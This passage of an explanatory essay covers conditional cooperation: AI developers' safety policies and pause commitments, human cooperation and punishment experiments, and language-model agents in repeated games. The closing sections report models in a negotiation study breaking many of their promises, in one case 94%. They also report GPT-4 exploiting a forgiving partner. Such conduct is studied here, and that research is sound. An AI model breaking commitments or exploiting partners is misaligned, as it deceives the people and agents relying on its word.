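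Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in 2023. The company originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

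In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026), Anthropic explains its rewrite of the policy as a response to a collective action problem. It had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It therefore separates what it will do regardless of other developers from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

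Its account of the old policy is a little too strong, because the earlier promise was firm but not wholly unconditional. From October 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to consider lowering its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

In an appendix to version 3.0, Anthropic makes some commitments that depend on its competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, which it defines as those able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

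| What competitors are doing | What Anthropic commits itself to |
|---|---|
| None will soon have a highly capable model | Make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
| All that have such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety case | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
| One has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
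| Some are close behind and cannot make a strong safety case | No commitment to delay |

The appendix leaves open the case in the last row, which matters most here because those competitors are the refusers. The company's own plans still apply in that case, including security research, extensive logging of its AI development and published risk reports. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it also remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, and a later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases outside the appendix.

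The second row makes Anthropic a conditional cooperator. Its commitment takes effect only if all the relevant competitors qualify, like a treaty that needs every signature, so one refuser releases Anthropic from it. Anthropic also requires "strong evidence" about those competitors. Two developers with the same clause could both be ready to hold back while each waits for proof about the other, much like Sugden's team reasoners without assurance. Anthropic hopes to reduce this danger by making its own safety work easy for others to check.

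If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would let OpenAI relax its own requirements in that area. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the release had happened, acknowledge the change publicly, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

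Google DeepMind was less specific in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025. It said that some safeguards do society little good unless all the relevant developers adopt them, and it recommended these to the whole industry. It added that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

The policies differ most when evidence about rivals is poor, as it often will be. OpenAI can relax its safeguards only if it has proof that a rival has been careless, so it must keep them in place when in doubt. Anthropic's second commitment requires the company to hold back only if it has proof that its rivals have been careful, which leaves it free to proceed when the evidence is unclear. Google DeepMind did not specify what evidence would count. Two developers that both followed OpenAI's clause also could not keep lowering their safeguards in response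 to each other, since each would have to stay more protective than the other.

### Whether such clauses are prudent or empty

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the simplest defence when he told *Time* magazine, as quoted by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments had not made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". An individual maximiser could reason this way, but the policy's own argument is closer to Regan's. It concerns the risk to everyone, and its conclusion is that a careful developer should do what is best given what the others are doing.

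That argument depends on whether acting alone makes things better or worse, which is a question of fact. In the four-person example, a lone contribution still raises the total, whereas in Regan's button-pushing case a lone push lowers it. Anthropic assumes that a lone pause would be like the lone push. It might be right, if the developers that took the lead were much less careful and if Anthropic's safety research depended on having the best models. But a pause might also slow the whole field slightly, or make it easier for others to pause. Anthropic's judgment on this may be biased, because it stands to lose a great deal of money by pausing.

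A conditional promise to pause can also influence rivals more than an unconditional one. Rivals benefit from an unconditional pause even if they keep going, but if a developer will pause only when they do, they have to pause to get that benefit. This is the usual argument for conditional cooperation. It applies to rivals that want others to show restraint, but not to a rival that would be glad to race alone.

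The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments it found reasonable. He credited the company for admitting this openly, which he thought better than quietly breaking the commitments later. A promise that a company would not have kept gives rivals no assurance, so replacing it with an honest statement may do less harm than it appears to. But doing so removes whatever pressure the old promise put on the company to finish its safeguards in time.

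A further danger is that each developer may correctly say its own system adds little to the risk that others already impose, and if they all proceed on that basis, the total risk can become very high. The individual maximiser in the four-person example reasons the same way. Anthropic guards against this to some extent. When it relies heavily on such an argument, its board and the trust that oversees the company must explicitly approve the risk report, which must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. These steps make the reasoning visible, but they don't stop several companies from each reaching the same conclusion.

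A joint scheme would deal with the danger more directly. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that when a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer should pause, and the others should pause related work, until adequate precautions are in place. Nobody would have to stop alone, but as in any group that relies on numbers, the developers must decide what to do about one that doesn't take part.

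### The pledges of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement about this problem, according to Fortune (2026). They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary, but did not ask their employers to stop.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in September that set out three steps. As he summarised them in a sequel, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, they differ a good deal in how far they depend on others:

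- Companies should admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this alone and has begun to do it.
- Democratic governments and the industry should govern the pace of AI together. No company can do this by itself.
- The United States should seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. This depends on two governments.

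The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment on evaluators. That commitment was the easiest of the three to make alone, since a company that admits evaluators gives up some secrecy but does not have to slow down. Evaluators could also make the other two commitments more feasible. A developer that will hold back only if its rivals do needs to know what they are doing, and trusted outside evaluators at each company could tell it.

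In November, in an early example of outside scrutiny, the research group METR estimated that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that this review had begun earlier and was separate from the embedded evaluators. Anthropic had given METR sensitive data and then redacted much of the report, partly to avoid showing others how to go faster. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. Rivals looking for assurance would have the same difficulty checking it.

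Anthropic also moved closer to meeting the conditions in its own appendix. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic said in a stock-market filing of 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build, and did not think its newest released model had reached that level. Under the later version of the policy, a model that crosses this threshold counts as highly capable, so the commitments about competitors may soon apply. But the commitment for a company in the lead probably won't apply if American developers are as close together as Amodei believes.

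On 30 November, Anthropic went further than those commitments required by delaying the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety, not to any incident. He called it substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and he was prepared to extend it. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

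The delay was unconditional, so it shows that a developer can take some action alone even in a close race. It was also limited. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued, which would make up for part of the lost time. A few hours after the announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but this was not a matching delay.

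Amodei thinks that example has more influence than people expect. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". In thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*|

A company that races to stay ahead so that it can lead by example may persuade others to follow, but it may also give them a reason to race. It is not clear from the pledges so far which effect is stronger.

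Amodei relies on law as well as example. UA.News quotes him as writing that only law can ensure wide compliance, and his proposals would let regulators block the training or release of models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities. Companies under that law could no longer refuse, so the question of whether to go ahead without them would largely disappear. It would remain for developers in other countries, who would be outside the law much as non-members are outside a climate club.

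## What people do when others refuse

AI companies considering a pause have to guess how their rivals would respond. The evidence about individual people is better, because economists have had thousands of them play cooperation games for money and recorded what they did when others did not cooperate.

These experiments are evidence about what would-be cooperators do and what it earns them, but not about what is rational. If payoffs include everything a player cares about, as Binmore holds, a person who gives up money to punish a free rider shows only that she cares about more than money. An experiment can therefore refute the claim that people maximise their earnings without being evidence against the claim that rational agents choose best replies.

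### Matching what others give

In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) asked 44 students in Zurich how much they would give to a common project for each amount the others might give. The students played in groups of four. Each had 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each member, including the contributor. Contributing a token therefore left the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off and the group 0.6 tokens better off in total.

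Each student first named a single contribution. She then filled in a table stating what she would give if the other three averaged 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20. A die throw picked one member of each group. Her table determined her contribution, and the other three gave the amounts they had first named. Any entry in the table could therefore count for real money. The students played only once, so nobody could build a reputation or persuade the others to give more. A student who cared only about maximising her own earnings would have entered zero in all 21 places.

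| Type | Students | What they entered |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 22 (50%) | More, the more the others gave |
| Free riders | 13 (30%) | Zero throughout |
| Hump-shaped | 6 (14%) | Close to the others' average up to 10 tokens, then less and less |
| Other | 3 (7%) | One token throughout (one student), or no clear pattern (two) |

Only one student promised a fixed contribution regardless of what the others did, and it was a single token. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations. They tightened the definitions of the types, which earlier researchers had not always applied consistently, and found largely the same pattern. Conditional cooperators were the most common type, free riders were frequent, and people who gave a fixed amount above the minimum were very rare.

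Like Gauthier's agent, conditional cooperators give little or nothing to refusers and pass up the chance to exploit people who contribute. They behave much like individual maximisers when nobody else gives, and differ from them only when others are willing to give. Unlike Gauthier's agent, most of them adjust how much they give gradually, with no threshold below which they stop.

They also tend to give a little less than others give. Only four of the 44 students matched the others exactly, and only 11.9% of the entries in the conditional cooperators' tables were above the others' average. Fischbacher and colleagues used this bias to explain why contributions fall in almost all repeated experiments of this kind. However, Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022) put 38.8% of participants in a group that matched others almost one for one.

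Suppose the willing members of a group of four each give 10 tokens in the first round, then respond to the other three members' average contribution in the previous round. The table shows what each willing member gives.

| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four who match exactly | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Four who give 90% of the others' average | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
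| Three who match exactly and one free rider | 10 | 6.7 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Three who give 90% and one free rider | 10 | 6 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

In the second group, contributions fall by more than half even though everyone is willing to cooperate. A single free rider makes them fall further, because each willing member responds to the group's average and so also gives less to the other two willing members. Someone who saw only the tenth round might conclude that all four were individual maximisers. If the willing members could direct their contributions to one another, they would avoid much of this decline, as the smaller groups in the previous section did.

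### Expecting too little of others

People who decide whether to cooperate based on what they expect of others may hold back because they expect too little cooperation. Andre, Boneva and colleagues ran the same experiment with 101,123 people in 125 countries for *Homo cooperans* (2026). According to the University of Bonn's *Most people cooperate* (2026), each person was paired with a stranger from the same country and chose between receiving $100 and receiving $70. If both chose $70, the researchers would donate $400 to fighting climate change. Worldwide, 69% chose $70, but people expected only 47% to. They underestimated their compatriots in 124 of the 125 countries. In Germany, 86% cooperated and the average guess was 47.6%.

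An error of this size could change some people's decisions. Someone who cooperates gives up $30 for certain and achieves something only if her partner cooperates too. If the chance of that is 47%, cooperating is worthwhile if she values the donation at $64 or more. If the chance is 69%, she needs to value it at only about $43. When the researchers told some participants that most people in the world consider climate change a serious problem, those participants expected more of others and cooperated more themselves, though SAFE (2026), a financial research institute in Frankfurt, describes the increase in cooperation as modest.

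The 69% does not measure how people treat known refusers. In this game, cooperating with a refuser wastes $30 and triggers no donation, so even someone who cared only about the climate would have no reason to do it. The choice resembles Regan's button-pushing case more than the prisoner's dilemma, where one-sided cooperation benefits the other player.

People who doubt that others will contribute can also spend their money on protecting themselves, as when a town builds its own flood defences instead of helping to limit global warming. Malthouse and colleagues (2026) studied games with this option in *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations*. Inequality rose in every country. Groups often failed to provide the public solution, and members who had started with less money were then left without protection. Groups were more likely to succeed when people contributed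 early and when they cooperated conditionally.

### The dispute over confusion

Some researchers suspect that many apparent conditional cooperators have misunderstood the game. If so, contributions fall mainly because people gradually learn which choice earns them the most, rather than because free riders disappoint them.

Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, tested this by having people play with computers, whose welfare nobody has reason to care about. The players divided into the same types as before. Those who misunderstood how to maximise their income tended to cooperate more, and the usual control questions did not guarantee understanding. Playing with a computer in the usual way need not be a mistake, since people might carry over a habit of matching others that they formed with other people. But habit alone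 would not explain why players who misunderstood the game tended to cooperate more.

In 2024, Wang, Li and colleagues reported a modified replication in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*. Participants could not start until they had answered every quiz question correctly. By their measure, only 2.5% of participants in one study and 4% in the other then misunderstood the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) replied in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74% of participants in the second study still got the 2016 team's question wrong. That question asks whether a player's most profitable contribution in a given round depends on what the others contribute. It doesn't, but a player who thinks her choice can influence the others in the same round may believe that it does. Strømland and colleagues also cite an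 earlier experiment in which about 40% of 2,042 participants failed a similar test after passing a quiz.

Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) added in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* that the 2024 experiment could not show that better instructions had removed the confusion, because it had no comparison group with the usual, lighter instructions. Its participants had also cooperated a good deal with computers. Wang and colleagues responded in *Reply to Strømland et al* that researchers should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation.

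Experiments on the role of learning also have conflicting results. Players usually see both what others gave and what they themselves earned, and either could cause contributions to decline. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) separated the two kinds of information in an experiment with 616 Swiss participants and concluded that learning about one's own earnings mattered more. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) had found that simple learning could not produce the pattern of decline usually attributed to conditional cooperators, and that confusion did not necessarily inflate estimates of cooperation.

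Confusion probably explains a substantial part of the measured cooperation, so the shares in the Zurich experiment are best read as upper estimates of how many people knowingly give up money to match others. Confusion is a weaker explanation of what people do when they can respond to a refuser directly.

### Paying to punish

An individual maximiser only withholds cooperation from a refuser, but many people will also pay to make the refuser worse off. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that people punished free riders heavily even when punishing cost them money and could bring them no material benefit. The further a free rider fell below the group's standard, the more the others punished them.

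*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) compared this behaviour among 1,120 university students in 16 places, from Boston to Muscat. The group size of four and the payoffs were the same as in the Zurich experiment, but each group stayed together for ten rounds. In one version, members learned what the others had given and could then assign each of them up to ten deduction points. Each point cost the punisher one token and took three from the target. Nobody learned who had punished them.

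In Boston, members spent an average of 2.74 tokens on punishing anyone who had given at least 11 tokens less than they had. A free rider punished at that rate by three members would lose about 25 tokens, roughly 8 for each punisher. Holding back would have saved the free rider at most 12, so free riding left them worse off. Since the groups stayed together, some of this punishment may have been meant to improve later behaviour, and a maximiser could punish for that reason too.

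That explanation is less convincing for what Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment, in which people punished members who had given at least as much as they did. There was very little of it in some places, but in others people punished generous members as harshly as free riders. Revenge seems to be part of the reason, because people who had lost tokens to punishment in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next. They could not know who had punished them, but the high contributors were the obvious suspects. Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law.

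Without punishment, average contributions ranged from 4.9 tokens in the least cooperative place to 11.5 in the most cooperative. With punishment, they ranged from about 6 tokens (29% of the endowment) to 18 (90%). Places with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions, and in some of them punishment did not raise cooperation. A cooperative agent that punishes refusers is therefore relying on them to see the punishment as deserved. If they don't, the agent may use up resources on punishment and then suffer retaliation as well.

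### Rejecting low offers

People respond similarly to those who demand too much. A responder in the ultimatum game who rejects $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to deprive the proposer of $8. Many people reject low offers, and they have done so even in games played for large sums. Confusion is unlikely to explain this, because the choice between $2 and nothing is simple.

Herrmann and colleagues note that most of the earlier large-scale evidence across cultures came from bargaining games of this kind in small-scale societies. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues found wide differences between these societies. Responders among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon accepted almost any offer, while some among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea rejected offers of more than half the money, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation to the giver. People in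 different places evidently have different ideas of acceptable terms, which fits Binmore's view that norms of fairness are local conventions. A partner may therefore reject an offer of 12 each for reasons that the agent offering it would not foresee.

An agent that rejects the slanted plan in the four-round case gives up 1 point and deprives the demander of 6. People in the punishment experiments paid 1 token to take away only 3. If they responded to the four-round case in the same way, many would reject the plan and get 8 points rather than accept it and get 9.

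### Playing against an extortioner

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested whether people give in to extortion strategies. Sixty first-year biology students each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. Two programs were extortionate. The other two were generous, meaning they opened by cooperating, always returned cooperation and forgave some defections. The researchers did not tell the students that they were playing against a program or how long the game would last. According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses the data, each player earned 30 cents a round when both cooperated and 10 when both defected. If only one defected, that player got 50 cents and the other got nothing.

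A student who wanted only money would have done best, against any of the programs, to cooperate in every round.

| | Against extortionate programs | Against generous programs |
|---|---|---|
| Students' rate of cooperation, all rounds | 34.2% | 67.7% |
| First ten rounds | 30.3% | 53.0% |
| Last ten rounds | 39.7% | 76.0% |
| Students who always cooperated in the last ten rounds | under 14% | over 63% |
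| Students who never did so in the last ten rounds | a third | 1 in 30 |
| Program's earnings per round (milder and stronger version) | 20.8 and 19.2 cents | 23.5 and 23.7 cents |

Few students gave in completely. The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones.

Resistance also cost the students money. The stronger extortioner was designed to gain three times as much as its partner, relative to what each would get from mutual defection. Based on its published rules, a student who always cooperated could expect about 19 cents a round, while the program would get about 37. The students' total earnings work out to about 13 cents a round, and the program got 19. Resisting therefore cost the students roughly 6 cents a round and the program about 18.

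Hilbe and colleagues regard this as a form of costly punishment. They doubted that the students simply had too little time to learn what paid best, because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives to cooperate. More than half of the students also said afterwards that concern for equality had affected their decisions.

The students cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% of the time after it had defected. A person who responds this way, like the forgiving tit-for-tat player described earlier, can resist extortion without noticing it, so some of the students' resistance may not have required any judgment about fairness.

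The students' resistance could not improve their terms because the programs never changed their strategy. Other researchers have therefore studied extortion between human players, who can change theirs. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people tried to get more than their partners but succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of an equilibrium. In the other games, their attempts made cooperation break down.

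Outside rewards can make an extortioner less likely to yield when others refuse. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports an experiment in which some players could win a €10 bonus for outcompeting their partners. The partners of those who behaved like extortioners often defected in response, at their own expense. This would have left the extortioners with less than generous players earned, but the bonus more than made up the difference, and they did not become more cooperative in the later rounds. Refusing bad terms puts pressure on the person demanding them only if that person needs the agreement, and these extortioners had another source of income.

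The same was true of players who could replace their partners. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* reports on groups in which one player had this power. Of 29 such players, 13 behaved as extortioners, cooperating in 37.1% of rounds while their partners cooperated in 59.2%. The extortioners averaged 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1, while the powerful players who did not extort averaged 22.1. In the earlier search example, being able to leave protected the would-be cooperator from a demander. Here the demander could replace its partners, and they tended to give in.

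## What AI agents do when others refuse

Developers can train an AI agent to respond to a refusal in a particular way, whereas experimenters can only record how people respond. Developers have less control over whom the agent meets. Stastny and colleagues considered companies that independently train agents and then leave them to negotiate with each other on the companies' behalf.

### Agents trained on different ideas of fairness

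In the simplest game, two agents repeatedly choose between B and S. If both choose B, the first agent gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each, and if their choices differ, they get nothing. B gives the higher total, while S gives more to the worse-off agent. Tossing a coin to decide between the two would give averages of 3 and 1.5, which is the outcome Nash's bargaining solution selects. Neither agent can gain by failing to match the other, so they can fail only by disagreeing over which outcome to aim for.

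A second game adds the temptation to act alone. Two agents move around a grid on which coins appear in pairs. They can collect one coin only by stepping on it together, which gives the highest total payoff but benefits one agent more than the other. Only the less favoured agent can collect the other coin, and it does so alone. A standard that counts equality as well as the total payoff lets that agent take the second coin occasionally.

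Stastny and colleagues used two learning algorithms that usually produce cooperation in simpler games. In the first, each agent considers how its actions will affect what its partner learns. The second adapts tit-for-tat to games where no single move counts as cooperating. The agent first learns how to punish and which joint behaviour best meets some standard, such as the highest total payoff. It then keeps to that behaviour until it detects a defection.

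In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and in a grid game with one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents usually cooperated when they met. In the two new games, they did a little worse if they had trained on the same standard of fairness, and much worse if they had trained on different ones. In the choice game, the tit-for-tat agents had no way to respond to a partner that kept choosing the other option. In the new grid game, an agent sometimes mistook a partner with a different standard for one that was refusing to cooperate, and punished it.

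The remedy was to give each tit-for-tat agent a set of acceptable standards. Stastny and colleagues call such an agent norm-adaptive. It starts with one standard from its set. If its partner seems to be following another standard, the agent picks again at random from the set. It punishes only if it still detects defection. The table gives scores from the grid game, where 1 is the best possible result by one of the two standards and 0 is a complete failure to cooperate.

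| One agent accepts | The other agent accepts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total only | Less inequality only | 0.12 |
| Highest total only | Either | 0.69 |
| Either | Less inequality only | 0.91 |
| Either | Either | 0.91 |

One flexible agent was enough to prevent most of the failure. The failure also depended on which agent held which standard. When the agents swapped standards, they scored 0.92 even when neither was flexible, presumably because each then held the standard that favoured the other.

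But a flexible agent gives way to an inflexible one. In the choice game, if the first agent accepts either standard and its partner insists on S, the first agent gets 2 a round instead of the 4 it could have had. A company that expects to meet flexible agents therefore has a reason to build an inflexible one, as in the commitment race.

Stastny and colleagues also showed that this trade-off has a limit that better design cannot remove. If each agent in the choice game follows its preferred standard, and each standard is an equilibrium, then neither agent can get more than the other's standard would have given it, which is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. An agent that did better against such partners would no longer be playing an equilibrium strategy, so others could exploit it.

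Unlike real negotiators, the agents in these experiments knew each other's payoffs and had a list of acceptable standards that the researchers had written for them.

### GPT-4 and the partner that defected once

Much of the later research uses language models, which can play a game from a written description without training for it. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had five models play ten-round games against each other and against simple programs. They submitted the paper in 2023 and published it in 2025, and their strongest model was GPT-4.

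In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other player gets nothing. The models were told that there would be ten rounds. The table shows the share of rounds in which each model defected.

| Model | Partner always defects | Partner always cooperates | Partner defects in round one, then always cooperates |
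|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| text-davinci-002 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| text-davinci-003 | 40% | 90% | 10% |
| Claude 2 | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 0% | 90% |

Two of the models cooperated in every round, even with a partner that never did, and scored nothing against it. Claude 2 defected most of the time against all three programs. GPT-4 cooperated until its partner defected once and then never cooperated again, as grim trigger would. It kept cooperating with a partner that had never defected, although defecting would have earned it 100 points instead of 80.

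Akata and colleagues checked whether their wording had caused this. They changed the order and names of the options, the cover story and the unit of payment, and GPT-4 still hardly ever returned to cooperation. In one set of variations, the rate of joint cooperation was at most 10%, except in two versions that paid in coins. GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds even when they told it in advance that its partner would defect once and then cooperate.

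This response is hard to call a mistake, because the partner never retaliated. GPT-4 scored 90 against it and would have scored 72 by cooperating throughout. The experiment can't show whether GPT-4 was refusing to forgive or had accurately judged that the partner was safe to exploit. The finding that GPT-4 rarely forgave is sound for a bare description of the game, but GPT-4 began to cooperate again when Akata and colleagues told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

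GPT-4 did worse in a game that required compromise. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to choose the same option but have different favourites. If they match, the player whose favourite was chosen gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they don't, both get nothing. People often solve this by taking turns. Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the two options, but GPT-4 acted as a demander and chose its own favourite in every round. The two matched half the time, so GPT-4 scored 50 points instead of the 85 it would have scored by taking turns.

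GPT-4 could predict its partner's moves when asked, but did not use the predictions when choosing its own. It coordinated better when the researchers had it make a prediction before each choice. The same technique increased coordination and joint cooperation with human players, who also more often believed they were playing with a person.

### Whether other models respond differently

GPT-4 was less forgiving than some other models of its time. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes 100-round games in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated at least as much as a typical person. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving towards partners that defected only occasionally.

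Later models also differ in how well they settle on one of two competing outcomes. *FAIRGAME* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the end of repeated Battle of the Sexes games, while GPT-4o coordinated moderately well and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds that cooperation differs across both providers and model generations. Newer models therefore differ from GPT-4, but these results don't show a steady trend towards forgiveness or compromise. A cooperative agent can predict little about how its partner will respond just from knowing that the partner is a recent language model.

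*Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) reports that letting models communicate consistently improved coordination in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but that GPT-4o coordinated better without communication in the Battle of the Sexes. Results in that game also varied considerably between Arabic, English and Vietnamese.

All these experiments are also hard to interpret because the prisoner's dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes appear in many textbooks, so a model may recognise the game and repeat what it has read about it. Renaming the options only partly guards against this, because a model can still recognise the game from its payoffs. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) found that suitably calibrated models reproduced the overall pattern of human choices. It then registered predictions for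 versions of the games outside the original set. Comparing those predictions with what people do is a better test, since a model cannot have read the results in advance.

### Promises and contracts on a board

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, July 2026) adapted Colored Trails, an older research game, so that models could bargain, make promises and sign contracts.

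Two players, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. The start and the goal are green. Half of the other squares are red and half are blue. Entering a square takes one chip of its colour. Red begins with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and one that doesn't gets nothing. The shortest routes take six chips, so a player that can follow one without help finishes with 70 points.

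The layout of the squares determines how far the players need each other:

- On an independent board, each player can reach the goal alone.
- On a mutually dependent board, neither can, and each needs exactly two chips from the other.
- On an asymmetric board, Red can reach the goal alone but Blue needs at least one of Red's chips.

In the main version of the game, players promise to supply the chips for some of each other's later moves instead of handing chips over in advance, and either player can break its promise. A player that has already received all the help it needs is in the same position as an agent in the last round of the four-round case.

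Wyse and colleagues tested six models from 2025, usually pairing each with a copy of itself. They told each model that it was a selfish agent and should cooperate only if it would strictly benefit, reasoning that an agent acting for somebody should put that person's interests first. The results are therefore evidence about how models cooperate under that instruction, and don't show how generous they would be without it.

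Without contracts, the models broke 32% of their promises on average. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Both players reached the goal in 60% of games.

In other games, the players could first spend up to eight turns negotiating a contract in one of three formats. On average, the models accepted 86% of contracts.

| Contract | What the players agree | How the game enforces it | Contracts accepted | Both reach the goal |
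|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 60% |
| Squares, in code | Which squares each will pay for | It transfers the chips automatically | 80% | 79% |
| Squares, in plain language | Which squares each will pay for | A judge model reads the negotiation and rules on each move | 87% | 57% |
| Points, in code | How many points each will give the other for reaching the goal, up to 20 | It transfers the points at the end | 92% | 62% |

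The contracts did not make the models more trustworthy. Players could still make ordinary promises alongside a contract, and they broke these about as often as before, between 29% and 33% of the time. The contract for squares in code helped because the players needed fewer such promises.

On mutually dependent boards, both players reached the goal in only 46% of games with the plain-language contract, compared with 61% with no contract and 79% with the contract in code. This happened even though the judge made only three errors in the 1,155 moves it approved. Both versions of the contract covered about 1.3 of the two squares each player needed. The players had to arrange the rest through further promises, but those with the plain-language contract proposed less than half as many as those with the contract in code. When they declined a trade, they cited the contract as a reason 94% of the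 time, compared with 74% for players with the contract in code.

### Slanted contracts and a strong fallback

On asymmetric boards, Red resembles a partner that can walk away. The contract for squares in code raised Blue's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to Red's. Red has no selfish reason to help unless it gets something in return, because each chip it spends on Blue lowers its own score by 5 points.

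A points contract lets Blue offer points in exchange for help. Many of these contracts were very unequal, and on 39% of asymmetric boards, only one player would receive any points under the contract. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red first asked for 20 points in return for a single chip, and the two agreed on 18 for Red and none for Blue.

Whether this deal is slanted depends on the fallback. Suppose Red can follow a shortest route alone, so that without a deal Red gets 70 points and Blue gets nothing. If Red pays for one of Blue's squares and receives 18 points, Red finishes with 83 and Blue with 57, so Blue keeps most of the gain. An equal division of the gain would leave Red with 105 and Blue with 35, but the 20-point limit did not allow it. A defender of full cooperation, who thinks the fallback should not affect the terms, would have Blue give Red only 5 points, leaving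 both with 70.

Red did better by bargaining hard. When it issued an ultimatum in points contracts on asymmetric boards, it gained an average of 7.4 points more than it gave. Red also benefited from information. It negotiated a net 12.9 points when copies of GPT-4.1 could see each other's positions and chips, and 5.1 when they could not. Program equilibrium depends on transparency, but greater transparency can also let a demander see how much its partner needs the deal.

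### Models that chose to go alone

Wyse and colleagues recorded several kinds of refusal. On an independent board, Qwen-3-30B worked out that it could score 70 by itself, so it declined every contract and said, "I will go alone." This was reasonable because it did not need its partner. On an asymmetric board, Claude Haiku 4.5 said it had no need to trade and would help only on terms highly favourable to itself, which makes it a demander.

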